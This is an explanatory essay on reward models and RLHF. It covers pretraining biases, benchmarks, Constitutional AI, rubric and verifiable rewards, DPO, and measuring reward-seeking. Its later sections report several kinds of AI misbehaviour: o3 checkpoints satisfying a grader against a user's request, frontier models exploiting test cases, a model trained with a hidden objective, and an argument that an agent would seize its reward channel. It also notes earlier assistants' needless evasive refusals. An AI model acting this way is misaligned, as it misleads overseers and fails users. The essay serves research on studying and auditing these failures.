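Developers build a reward model from a language model, so some of its preferences may predate the human comparisons it was trained on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts asked about the worst thing instead. They then compared words that experts had classified under agency, such as "success" and "skills", with those classified under communion, such as "love" and "friends".

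The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the Gemma-based ones did as answers to the positive prompts. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. In one pair of reward models, from the same developer and trained on the same comparisons, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

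The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words. To check that this difference was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data narrowed it further, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to make much difference. Even with that much data, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both.

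Yudkowsky's point about inductive bias probably explains this. Comparisons between ordinary chatbot answers contain little information about whether love is greater than freedom, so the network's existing leanings determine the scores. A KL penalty wouldn't correct these leanings, because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that has its own. However, these experiments measured scores for very short answers, not the behaviour of policies trained on those scores.

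### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers mostly compare reward models on fixed sets of answers. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced an early standard test of this kind, which checks whether a reward model scores the preferred answer to each prompt above a rejected one. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

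*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench with a harder test based on new prompts from people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes its 1,865 cases, which cover factual accuracy, staying on topic, maths, following precise instructions, safety and ties. Outside the ties group, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original. In Fein and colleagues' tests, DeBERTa got 26.4% and Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the rankings, got 89.4%. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored confident wrong answers above hedged correct ones more than half the time.

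Malik and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with performance in later use, but evidence about fixed tests in general is more mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Wen and others (not the team that studied misled raters) trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of error and then optimised policies against them. Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated with policy quality at 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO. So the score is informative, but reward models with similar scores can produce quite different policies.

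A correction can also reverse a reward model's bias without changing its overall accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the effect. It raised a reward model's accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% where the better answer had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

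### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens to a policy when developers correct one bias in its reward. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm draws several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. To discourage long answers, the researchers changed the reward to

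reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They ran the training four times with each of three values of λ, then tested the policies on MMLU and TriviaQA. TriviaQA is a set of general knowledge questions, and the model had to write its own answer to each one and say how confident it was.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on MMLU | 61% | 61% | 62% |
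| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held up. But with the strongest penalty, the model answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, while its stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also predicted less well which answers were correct. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left both accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused these effects.

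Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that hedging adds words and the reward model already gives it lower scores, so penalising length pushes the policy towards sounding sure. This fits what Fein and colleagues found about the same reward model, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Confidence rose by only four points, and most of the growing gap between confidence and accuracy came from the drop in accuracy, which could have other causes. The size of that drop is also uncertain, with a 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 of 29% to 52%. The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It is convincing evidence that correcting one bias can do damage elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the mechanism.

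### Why fixed answers can't reveal the problem

A test on fixed answers can confirm that length no longer affects the score, but the trained policy's behaviour also depends on what the reference model tends to write.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for a long answer and one for a confident tone, and a correction removes the point for length. Hedged answers are right 80% of the time and confident ones 50%, whatever their length. Two developers use this reward model with β = 1. The first developer's reference model writes half long hedged answers and half short confident ones. The second's writes half short hedged answers and half long confident ones. The formula for the ideal policy gives these results.

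| | Confident answers, before → after correction | Correct answers, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | 50% → 73% | 65% → 58% |
| Second developer | 88% → 73% | 54% → 58% |

Both policies write fewer long answers after the correction, but the effect on confidence differs. For the first developer, the rewards for length and confidence had pulled the policy in opposite directions, so removing the length reward left the pull towards confidence unopposed. The second developer's policy had earned both rewards with the same answers, so the correction also weakened the pull towards confidence. Yet any test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers would give both developers exactly the same result.

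Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. Every possible score on the fixed answers is the same in all four, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. In the first case, the correction simply works. In the second, it improves the policy but strengthens a different bias. In the third, it strengthens a different bias without improving anything, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without affecting other biases. Adding answers or categories to the benchmark doesn't make the cases distinguishable.

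They propose instead to optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, using best-of-n or a short training run, and compare the two. They prove that the changes in true quality and in other unwanted features are enough to tell the four cases apart. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and trying two or more reference models from different families. Developers should also report the spread of the scores, because a correction that halves every score leaves the rankings the same but makes the policy behave as though β had doubled.

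Such a test takes more resources than running a benchmark, and it needs a trustworthy measure of true quality, which developers often lack for the open-ended tasks where they rely on reward models. It can also detect shifts only towards features that somebody chose to measure, and it's unlikely that anyone would have included goblins among them before November 2025.

Few published corrections come close to this standard. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 and found that five lowered true quality in at least one reported setting. Another 12 improved the trained policy, but the papers report too little about other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 were published without any measurement of the policy's true quality. The evidence is therefore too limited to show whether most of the corrections fail. The five that lowered quality include Huang and colleagues' correction for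 length and Fein and colleagues' own method, although Fein's method improved results for four of the five reward models in the same test.

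## Judges that follow written rules, and rewards that need no judge

Correcting a reward model one bias at a time is slow, and a correction can strengthen a bias that nobody is measuring. Developers can instead change where the judgements come from. Anthropic tried this partly because its earlier assistant, trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, often refused to discuss controversial questions. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and after one such request the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the human judgements of helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness using 16 short written principles.

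### Critique, revision and comparison

The method starts with a model that ordinary RLHF has made helpful to everybody, including people with bad intentions. The researchers give it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell it to identify the harmful content in its answer and rewrite the answer without it. The model writes that the hack is an invasion of privacy, then revises its answer to advise against hacking. It revises each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random.

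The researchers did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. They fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. With the largest models, skipping the critique made almost no difference to how harmful the revisions were. Bai and colleagues kept it because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but an inaccurate critique is a poor explanation of why the answer improved.

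In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, is given the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one of the principles. It assigns a probability to each letter being the better answer, and these probabilities become the label. The researchers combined these 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a reward model on both. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF. Constitutional AI therefore still uses a reward model, but a language model supplies more than half of the comparisons used to train it.

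The labels are probabilities, so the loss from the Bradley-Terry model needs a small change. If d is the difference between the two scores and t is the probability that the feedback model gave to the first answer, the loss is

loss = −t × ln σ(d) − (1 − t) × ln σ(−d).

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = t, or d = ln(t/(1 − t)). The best gap between the scores is therefore 0.85 for a 70% label, while no finite gap is large enough for a 100% label.

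This became a problem when the researchers had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. Its reasoning usually ended firmly in favour of one answer, so the labels were close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which meant the target gap between the two responses' scores was never more than ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

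### Less harmful and less evasive

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human feedback. The models trained on AI feedback were also almost never evasive, and usually explained why they objected to a request.

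The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method. The researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers who had supplied the older human training data had no such instruction, and their choices had probably taught the reward model to favour evasion. The human-feedback model was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on. Fresh human comparisons under the new instructions might have closed part of the gap, but the study didn't collect any for training. Its stronger result is that the new method lowers the cost of changing what counts as a good refusal, because the researchers could edit a sentence and generate the labels again.

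AI feedback didn't prevent over-optimisation. Policies trained for too long became harsh towards users, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. As with the "stubbornly postponees" summaries, the policies had probably learned to reuse a phrase that scored well. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading the outputs.

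### The choices people still made

People supplied every comparison of helpfulness, including those used to train the model that wrote the critiques. Bai and colleagues wrote the principles and the worked examples that accompanied them. By their own account, they wrote the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought a larger group of people should eventually redevelop them. They also decided how to mix the two kinds of comparison and where to cap the labels.

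Sixteen principles are much easier to read than tens of thousands of human choices, which is probably the method's clearest advantage. But the principles don't fully determine the labels. Under one of them, the feedback model picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The model's idea of what such a person would say comes from its training data, so two feedback models could apply the same principle differently, much as reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed over love and freedom after identical training. To learn what a principle means in practice, a developer still has to read the resulting labels.

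Those labels can also differ from people's. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites three experiments in which AI feedback disagreed with people up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. It adds that AI feedback can't be a complete solution to alignment, because the model giving the feedback must first be aligned. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Constitutional AI* argues that the method as designed doesn't get very far towards solving alignment, because the training finds answers that work within some range of situations and developers then deploy the model.

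### Judges that reason before they score

In Constitutional AI, the feedback model's reasoning affects only the labels, and during reinforcement learning the reward model gives each answer a number without reasons. A newer kind of grader writes out its reasons every time it scores. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DeepSeek-GRM, built at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes down the principles that seem relevant, critiques the answers against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

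The choice of principles affects how accurately a model judges. Before building their judge, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles for some difficult chat questions from RewardBench, and kept only those that had led it to the right verdict. With these, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. With principles it had written itself, it reached 64.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 77.8% with the selected principles, and fell slightly with its own. Because the researchers used the correct verdicts to select the principles, the test doesn't show that a judge can find good principles unaided.

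They therefore trained the Gemma model to write better ones. They collected its judgements and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, leaving out questions it always got right. For questions it rarely got right, they sometimes told it which answer was best before asking for a judgement. The resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, particularly on reasoning tasks, which was one reason to add reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the judge gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. A stronger KL penalty than usual kept its judgements in the right format and guarded against severe biases.

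The correct verdicts can come from any set of preferences. If people made the original comparisons, DeepSeek-GRM learns to predict human choices, as an ordinary reward model does, but it has to write an argument first.

The judge's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next, so developers can improve a score by using more computation. They sample several judgements of the same answers, shuffle the order of the answers each time, and add up the scores. If each judgement gives a score from 1 to 10, eight judgements give a total from 8 to 80, which can also distinguish between answers more finely than a single score.

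Combining judgements reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. If a judge picks the better of two answers 65% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent judgements is right 83% of the time. If the judge instead picks the worse answer 65% of the time, perhaps because that answer is longer, the vote is wrong 83% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM's developers added another network to identify bad judgements before the vote. That network is an ordinary reward model that outputs a single number, so its errors can also affect the result.

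Liu and colleagues report that their judge beat existing methods on several benchmarks. They also report that taking extra samples from it could help more than using a larger model, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters. Reasoning alone doesn't explain these results, because an untrained language model acting as judge averaged 67.8 across four benchmarks, slightly below the 68.6 of an ordinary 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model. The judge is less efficient than an ordinary reward model because it has to write a page of text, often many times over, while the ordinary model reads the answer once. Its developers acknowledge this, and that it still does badly on some tasks.

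Other weaknesses come from using one language model to grade another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, includes evidence of self-preference, where a judge favours its own outputs. A developer who uses the same model as the judge and as the starting point for the policy may therefore reward the policy for sounding as it already does. Ulurmak and Kurban also warn that using models to evaluate models makes the results more uncertain unless somebody checks them against human judgements or tasks with known answers.

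### A checklist for each prompt

DeepSeek-GRM chooses its own principles each time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a more controlled approach, in which the grader gets a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. Every criterion has a weight. A simple version of the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where c is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't.

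Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for mentioning possible causes and 1 for plain language. An answer that tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance but mentions no causes earns 6/8, or 0.75. One that discusses the causes in plain language but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance earns 3/8. A developer can see why the first answer scored higher, which the single score from an ordinary reward model wouldn't show.

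The first answer would still earn 0.75 if it recommended a dangerous dose of some medicine, because the rubric doesn't list that mistake. Hibbard's objection to fixed laws is weaker here, since a rubric applies to only one prompt, but training still pushes the policy towards anything the rubric leaves out that makes the listed criteria easier to meet. Writing criteria for thousands of prompts is also a lot of work. If a language model writes them, its choice of criteria is another judgement that people have to check.

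Subjective criteria need a judge too. A language model can tell fairly reliably whether an answer mentions an ambulance, but a criterion such as "shows empathy" leaves nearly as much room for bias as a general question about quality.

### Rewards from automatic checks

*Rubrics as Rewards* points out that a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is a verifiable reward. A maths answer scores 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Code scores 1 if it passes a set of tests. No rater has to like the output, so flattery and a confident tone don't raise the score.

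Verifiable rewards also avoid one cause of over-optimisation. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs grow less like the reward model's training data, but checking for an exact match with a known answer stays just as accurate. Policies can therefore train against such a check for much longer, provided that it captures the task.

Passing a test often doesn't mean that a model has done the task properly. The programming model that Wen and colleagues trained often passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on frontier models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. They caution that these examples come from particular set-ups and don't establish how common the behaviour is.

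Checking only the final answer also leaves the policy's reasoning unchecked. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before the lucky guess. Rubrics can help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises false steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also reports that combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either alone.

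The main limit of rewards that need no judge is that they cover only some tasks. Liu and colleagues say that accurate rewards come mostly from environments with clear conditions for success and from hand-written rules for verifiable questions, which include coding tasks and some mathematics problems. An informal proof has no final answer to match, and neither does a summary, a letter of condolence or advice on whether to leave a job. Success on such tasks depends on several criteria that people weigh differently, so developers still need some source of judgements.

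### Removing the reward model but keeping the raters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the opposite approach to verifiable rewards. It keeps the human comparisons and removes the separate network that learns from them. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective,

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

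r(y) = β × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β × ln Z.

An output's reward is thus β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability, plus a term that is the same for every output to a given prompt. In the earlier example with β = 1, training raised the second answer's probability from 10% to 45% and lowered the first's from 90% to 55%. The logarithms of those factors are 1.5 and −0.5, and they differ by 2, as the two scores did.

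The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. If a rater chose output y₁ over output y₂, the loss for that pair becomes

loss = −ln σ(β × ln(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − β × ln(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂))).

The policy is the only unknown left, so developers can train it directly to make the raters' choices probable, just as they would have trained a reward model. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every choice has a predicted probability of 50%. Each step then makes chosen outputs more likely relative to rejected ones, with the largest changes on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

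"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that, under mild assumptions, every set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express corresponds to some policy, so the method loses no generality. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summaries and at single replies in a dialogue. It was also much simpler, because it needs no sampling from the policy during training.

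DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. The raters judge a fixed set of outputs, and nobody judges what the policy begins to write instead. The loss also depends only on how the probability of the chosen output changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%, and training reduces the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the policy has become less likely to write the answer that the rater preferred. The other 14 percentage points have gone to outputs that the rater may never have seen. DPO also doesn't correct for raters who are careless, misled or divided, because it learns from the same choices. It too can over-optimise.

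### Where human comparisons are still used

These methods rely less on reward models but still need human preferences. DPO trains directly on human comparisons, a reasoning judge can learn from them, and Constitutional AI kept them for helpfulness.

Some developers also still train ordinary reward models on people's choices. The *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe of 2025 included one, and OpenAI's rewards for GPT-4o that year drew on users' ratings. Both are consistent with using automatic checks for maths and code, and learned judgements for much of the rest. But these are only two recipes, and neither they nor OpenAI's 2026 post about the goblins establish how much of a current assistant's behaviour comes from human comparisons.

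### Is RLHF a useful first step?

In 2023 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on the robot experiments, defended his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a post about the survey by Casper and colleagues, quotes him calling RLHF a "basic solution" that would help researchers work on harder problems.

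Christiano expected simple RLHF to run into difficulties and possibly to prove unworkable, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But proposals such as debate and recursive reward modelling also need a network that learns from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, many researchers thought this was impractical for ordinary engineering reasons. In Christiano's view, showing that it worked let researchers find out which of the deeper problems were real.

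One objection to RLHF was that it makes AI systems more profitable and so speeds up dangerous progress. A critic argued that ChatGPT's success was mostly due to RLHF and had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would. Christiano replied that supervised training on good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that the public would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway. Raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model trained without reinforcement learning, which gives his critics some support but doesn't show how many people would have used a slightly worse ChatGPT.

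Another objection was that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid only what looks bad. Christiano answered that researchers can study this deliberately, by training a model with a weak overseer and checking its outputs with a stronger one. Wen and colleagues later did roughly this, using hurried raters as the weak overseer and known answers as the stronger check. Their experiment had flaws, but it supports his point that RLHF makes such failures easier to study. It doesn't show that developers will look for them in their own products.

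Casper and colleagues sorted the problems by whether better methods could solve them within RLHF. They call a problem fundamental if solving it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The table gives some of their examples.

| Source of the problem | Fixable within RLHF | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters, a partial view of what happened | Tasks too hard for people to judge, raters who can be misled |
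| Reward model | Difficult and expensive evaluation | One score for people who disagree, wrong generalisation from correct labels, reward hacking |
| Policy | Less varied outputs, biases from pretraining | Learning the wrong goal from correct rewards, a tendency to seek power |

They admit that the boundary between fixable and fundamental problems is not sharp. Mistaking a robot hand's apparent grasp for a real one counts as fixable, because the raters only needed a better view. Approving a convincing but false argument counts as fundamental, although a tool that checks quotations might help there too. Many of the fundamental problems would also affect other training methods.

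The two positions overlap. Christiano expected RLHF to need AI assistance for raters and training on deliberately difficult cases, and the survey recommends both. Much of the disagreement is about what still counts as RLHF. They differ more in how they emphasise the risks. Casper and colleagues warn against relying heavily on RLHF and want several safety measures that fail in different ways. Christiano thought the strongest arguments for failure applied mainly to systems more capable than people, and he considered it an open question how far beyond human ability the problems would start.

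Developers have taken up several of the survey's suggestions, at least in part. The clearest cases are AI feedback and rewards based on written instructions, though work on both was already under way when the survey appeared. OpenAI combines separate rewards, which resembles the survey's recommendation to use several objectives. DPO belongs to a family of supervised methods that the survey lists as alternatives to reinforcement learning. For other suggestions, such as reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, the evidence comes mostly from research.

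Companies' disclosure practices have changed less. Casper and colleagues asked companies to report how they choose raters, model disagreement and test their reward models. Ouyang and colleagues had published much of this for InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI explained what went wrong in its two later incidents in unusual detail, but did not disclose how much weight it gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or where the Nerdy reward came from.

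None of the replacements for human raters addresses the survey's point that a policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Casper and colleagues cite a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF ends up pursuing the process that delivers its reward instead of the task. That could happen even with a perfect rubric or a flawless test, because a policy whose goal is to do the task well and one whose goal is a high score may behave identically throughout training.

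## Testing whether trained models pursue the grader's approval

PPO doesn't require a policy to represent reward, so training could produce useful habits without making the policy pursue a high score. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, and it could also learn to predict what the grader will favour and produce that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. For years they could only argue about whether it would happen, but they have recently begun to measure it.

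### Habits or a target

The best-known argument for habits is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the number only changes the network. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing trash, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button once it became clever enough to understand it, since nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about the button. A robot that cares about putting trash away would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about buttons.

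Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that want it. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not pursue it above all else. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

Turner argues against a strong claim about "reward optimizers", by which he means systems that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He thought that intelligent systems would probably have some weaker interest in reward, and that two conditions might strengthen it. The first is training on a broad range of tasks. Solving mazes and writing sonnets take different skills, but training on either could reinforce a habit of thinking about reward. The second is starting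 from a pretrained language model, a case he said he had not yet tried to analyse.

Companies now train their assistants in ways that meet both conditions. Training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in a robot that has no concept of reward, but a language model can have such thoughts from the first update. The essay argues well against the view that reward becomes the goal by definition, but it leaves open whether reward becomes the goal in language models.

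### An agent that investigates its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a much more alarming conclusion about an idealised agent that has to learn from observation what its reward depends on. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell which one it depends on. To find out, the agent can put a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, and from that point the agent tries to control what the camera sees. It can always make the camera a little safer by using more energy,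 so it ends up competing with people for all the energy on Earth.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms theories about how its surroundings work at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands what new information is worth and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the intended theory (the box) over the literal one (the camera).
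4. An experiment to tell the two theories apart costs little.
5. If nobody can show that an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera theory a 1% chance, and running the experiment loses the agent one unit of reward. If the camera theory is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 per step from then on. Over 1,000 steps, the experiment has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, so it is worth running. Over 100 steps, the expected benefit is only 0.4, so it isn't. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as one remedy, though they have concerns about all the remedies they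 discuss. Whether the third assumption holds is a version of the dispute over smiley faces, since it also depends on which generalisations a learning method prefers.

The weakest point is a premise behind the first two assumptions, that the agent chooses its actions by predicting reward. Turner's robot doesn't choose its actions this way, though in some tasks a policy could hardly succeed otherwise. For example, a policy might have to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each and only the score to learn the rules from. To do well, it must form hypotheses about what raises the score and act on them. But it may do this because the score is good evidence of what the player is supposed to do, and it need not pursue high scores anywhere else.

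The idealised agent also observes its reward, whereas in RLHF the score normally never appears in the input of the chat assistant being trained. The assistant therefore can't test two theories about the score. Its beliefs about the grader have to come from text it has read, clues in the task, or the accumulated effect of many updates. Neither argument can establish whether the assistant acts on such beliefs.

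### A model that learned what reward models like

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, showed that researchers can deliberately train a language model to pursue its grader's approval. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that this second stage had never rewarded. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

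The researchers then gave the model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained, and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams identified the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried prompts meant to make the model reveal it, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that some auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

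Kocher and colleagues propose a cheaper way to start such an audit. They run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same ordinary text. At each position, they calculate

change in a token's score = fine-tuned model's score − original model's score,

where the score is the number the model assigns to a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. They then count which tokens appear most often among the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. On models with planted biases, one pass of this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases. That gives an auditor somewhere to look. It doesn't explain why the model favours those words, and a harmless habit of style could leave the same kind of trace as an attempt to please a grader.

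Marks and colleagues deliberately built reward-seeking into their model, so their experiment provides little evidence of how often reward-seeking develops by itself. However, the model acquired its beliefs about reward models from text in its training data. Published research on the biases of real reward models could also end up in the training data of later language models.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

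The most direct test of whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints are copies of the network saved partway through a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

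Some checkpoints wrote openly about graders in their reasoning. When a user asked for an odd number but the attached data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, a late checkpoint explicitly chose to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to provoke such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's actions, so the researchers asked whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed something else about the grader.

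To test whether a model pursues the grader's approval, the researchers had to change what it believed the grader wanted. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt didn't work well, because capable models recognised the test. In one transcript, a model picked the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice. So the researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents written by a language model, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that treated the desired belief as fact. Fine-tuning gave the model the belief without a prompt that could make it suspicious. The documents described only what graders and other parties wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't copy an example.

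The first version of the test failed because a model's beliefs about one party could change its beliefs about another. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that European Union law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help users might follow a grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it.

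The solution was to plant two opposing preferences at once. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. Another copy learns the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they write different code, and a wish to serve users can't explain the difference. The measure is

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the feature) − logit(rate when the other party wants it),

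where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logistic function in reverse. The rate is the share of outputs that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Because the gap uses logits, a rise from 90% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 59%, which makes it easier to compare features that start from very different rates.

The researchers used three choices of coding style that have no right answer: the type of quotation mark, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. They paired the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another. They used about 4,600 documents for each party and preference, and matched the amount of text on the two sides of each pair.

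### Does the test find the right target?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the rate of one coding style by 81 percentage points.

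On three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead of users. The researchers suggest that its training had only partly worked, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the gap had moved towards users. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The test might also be somewhat biased towards the grader, perhaps because the documents about graders were more believable or easier to remember than the others. Comparing gaps between checkpoints is safer than relying on any single gap, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

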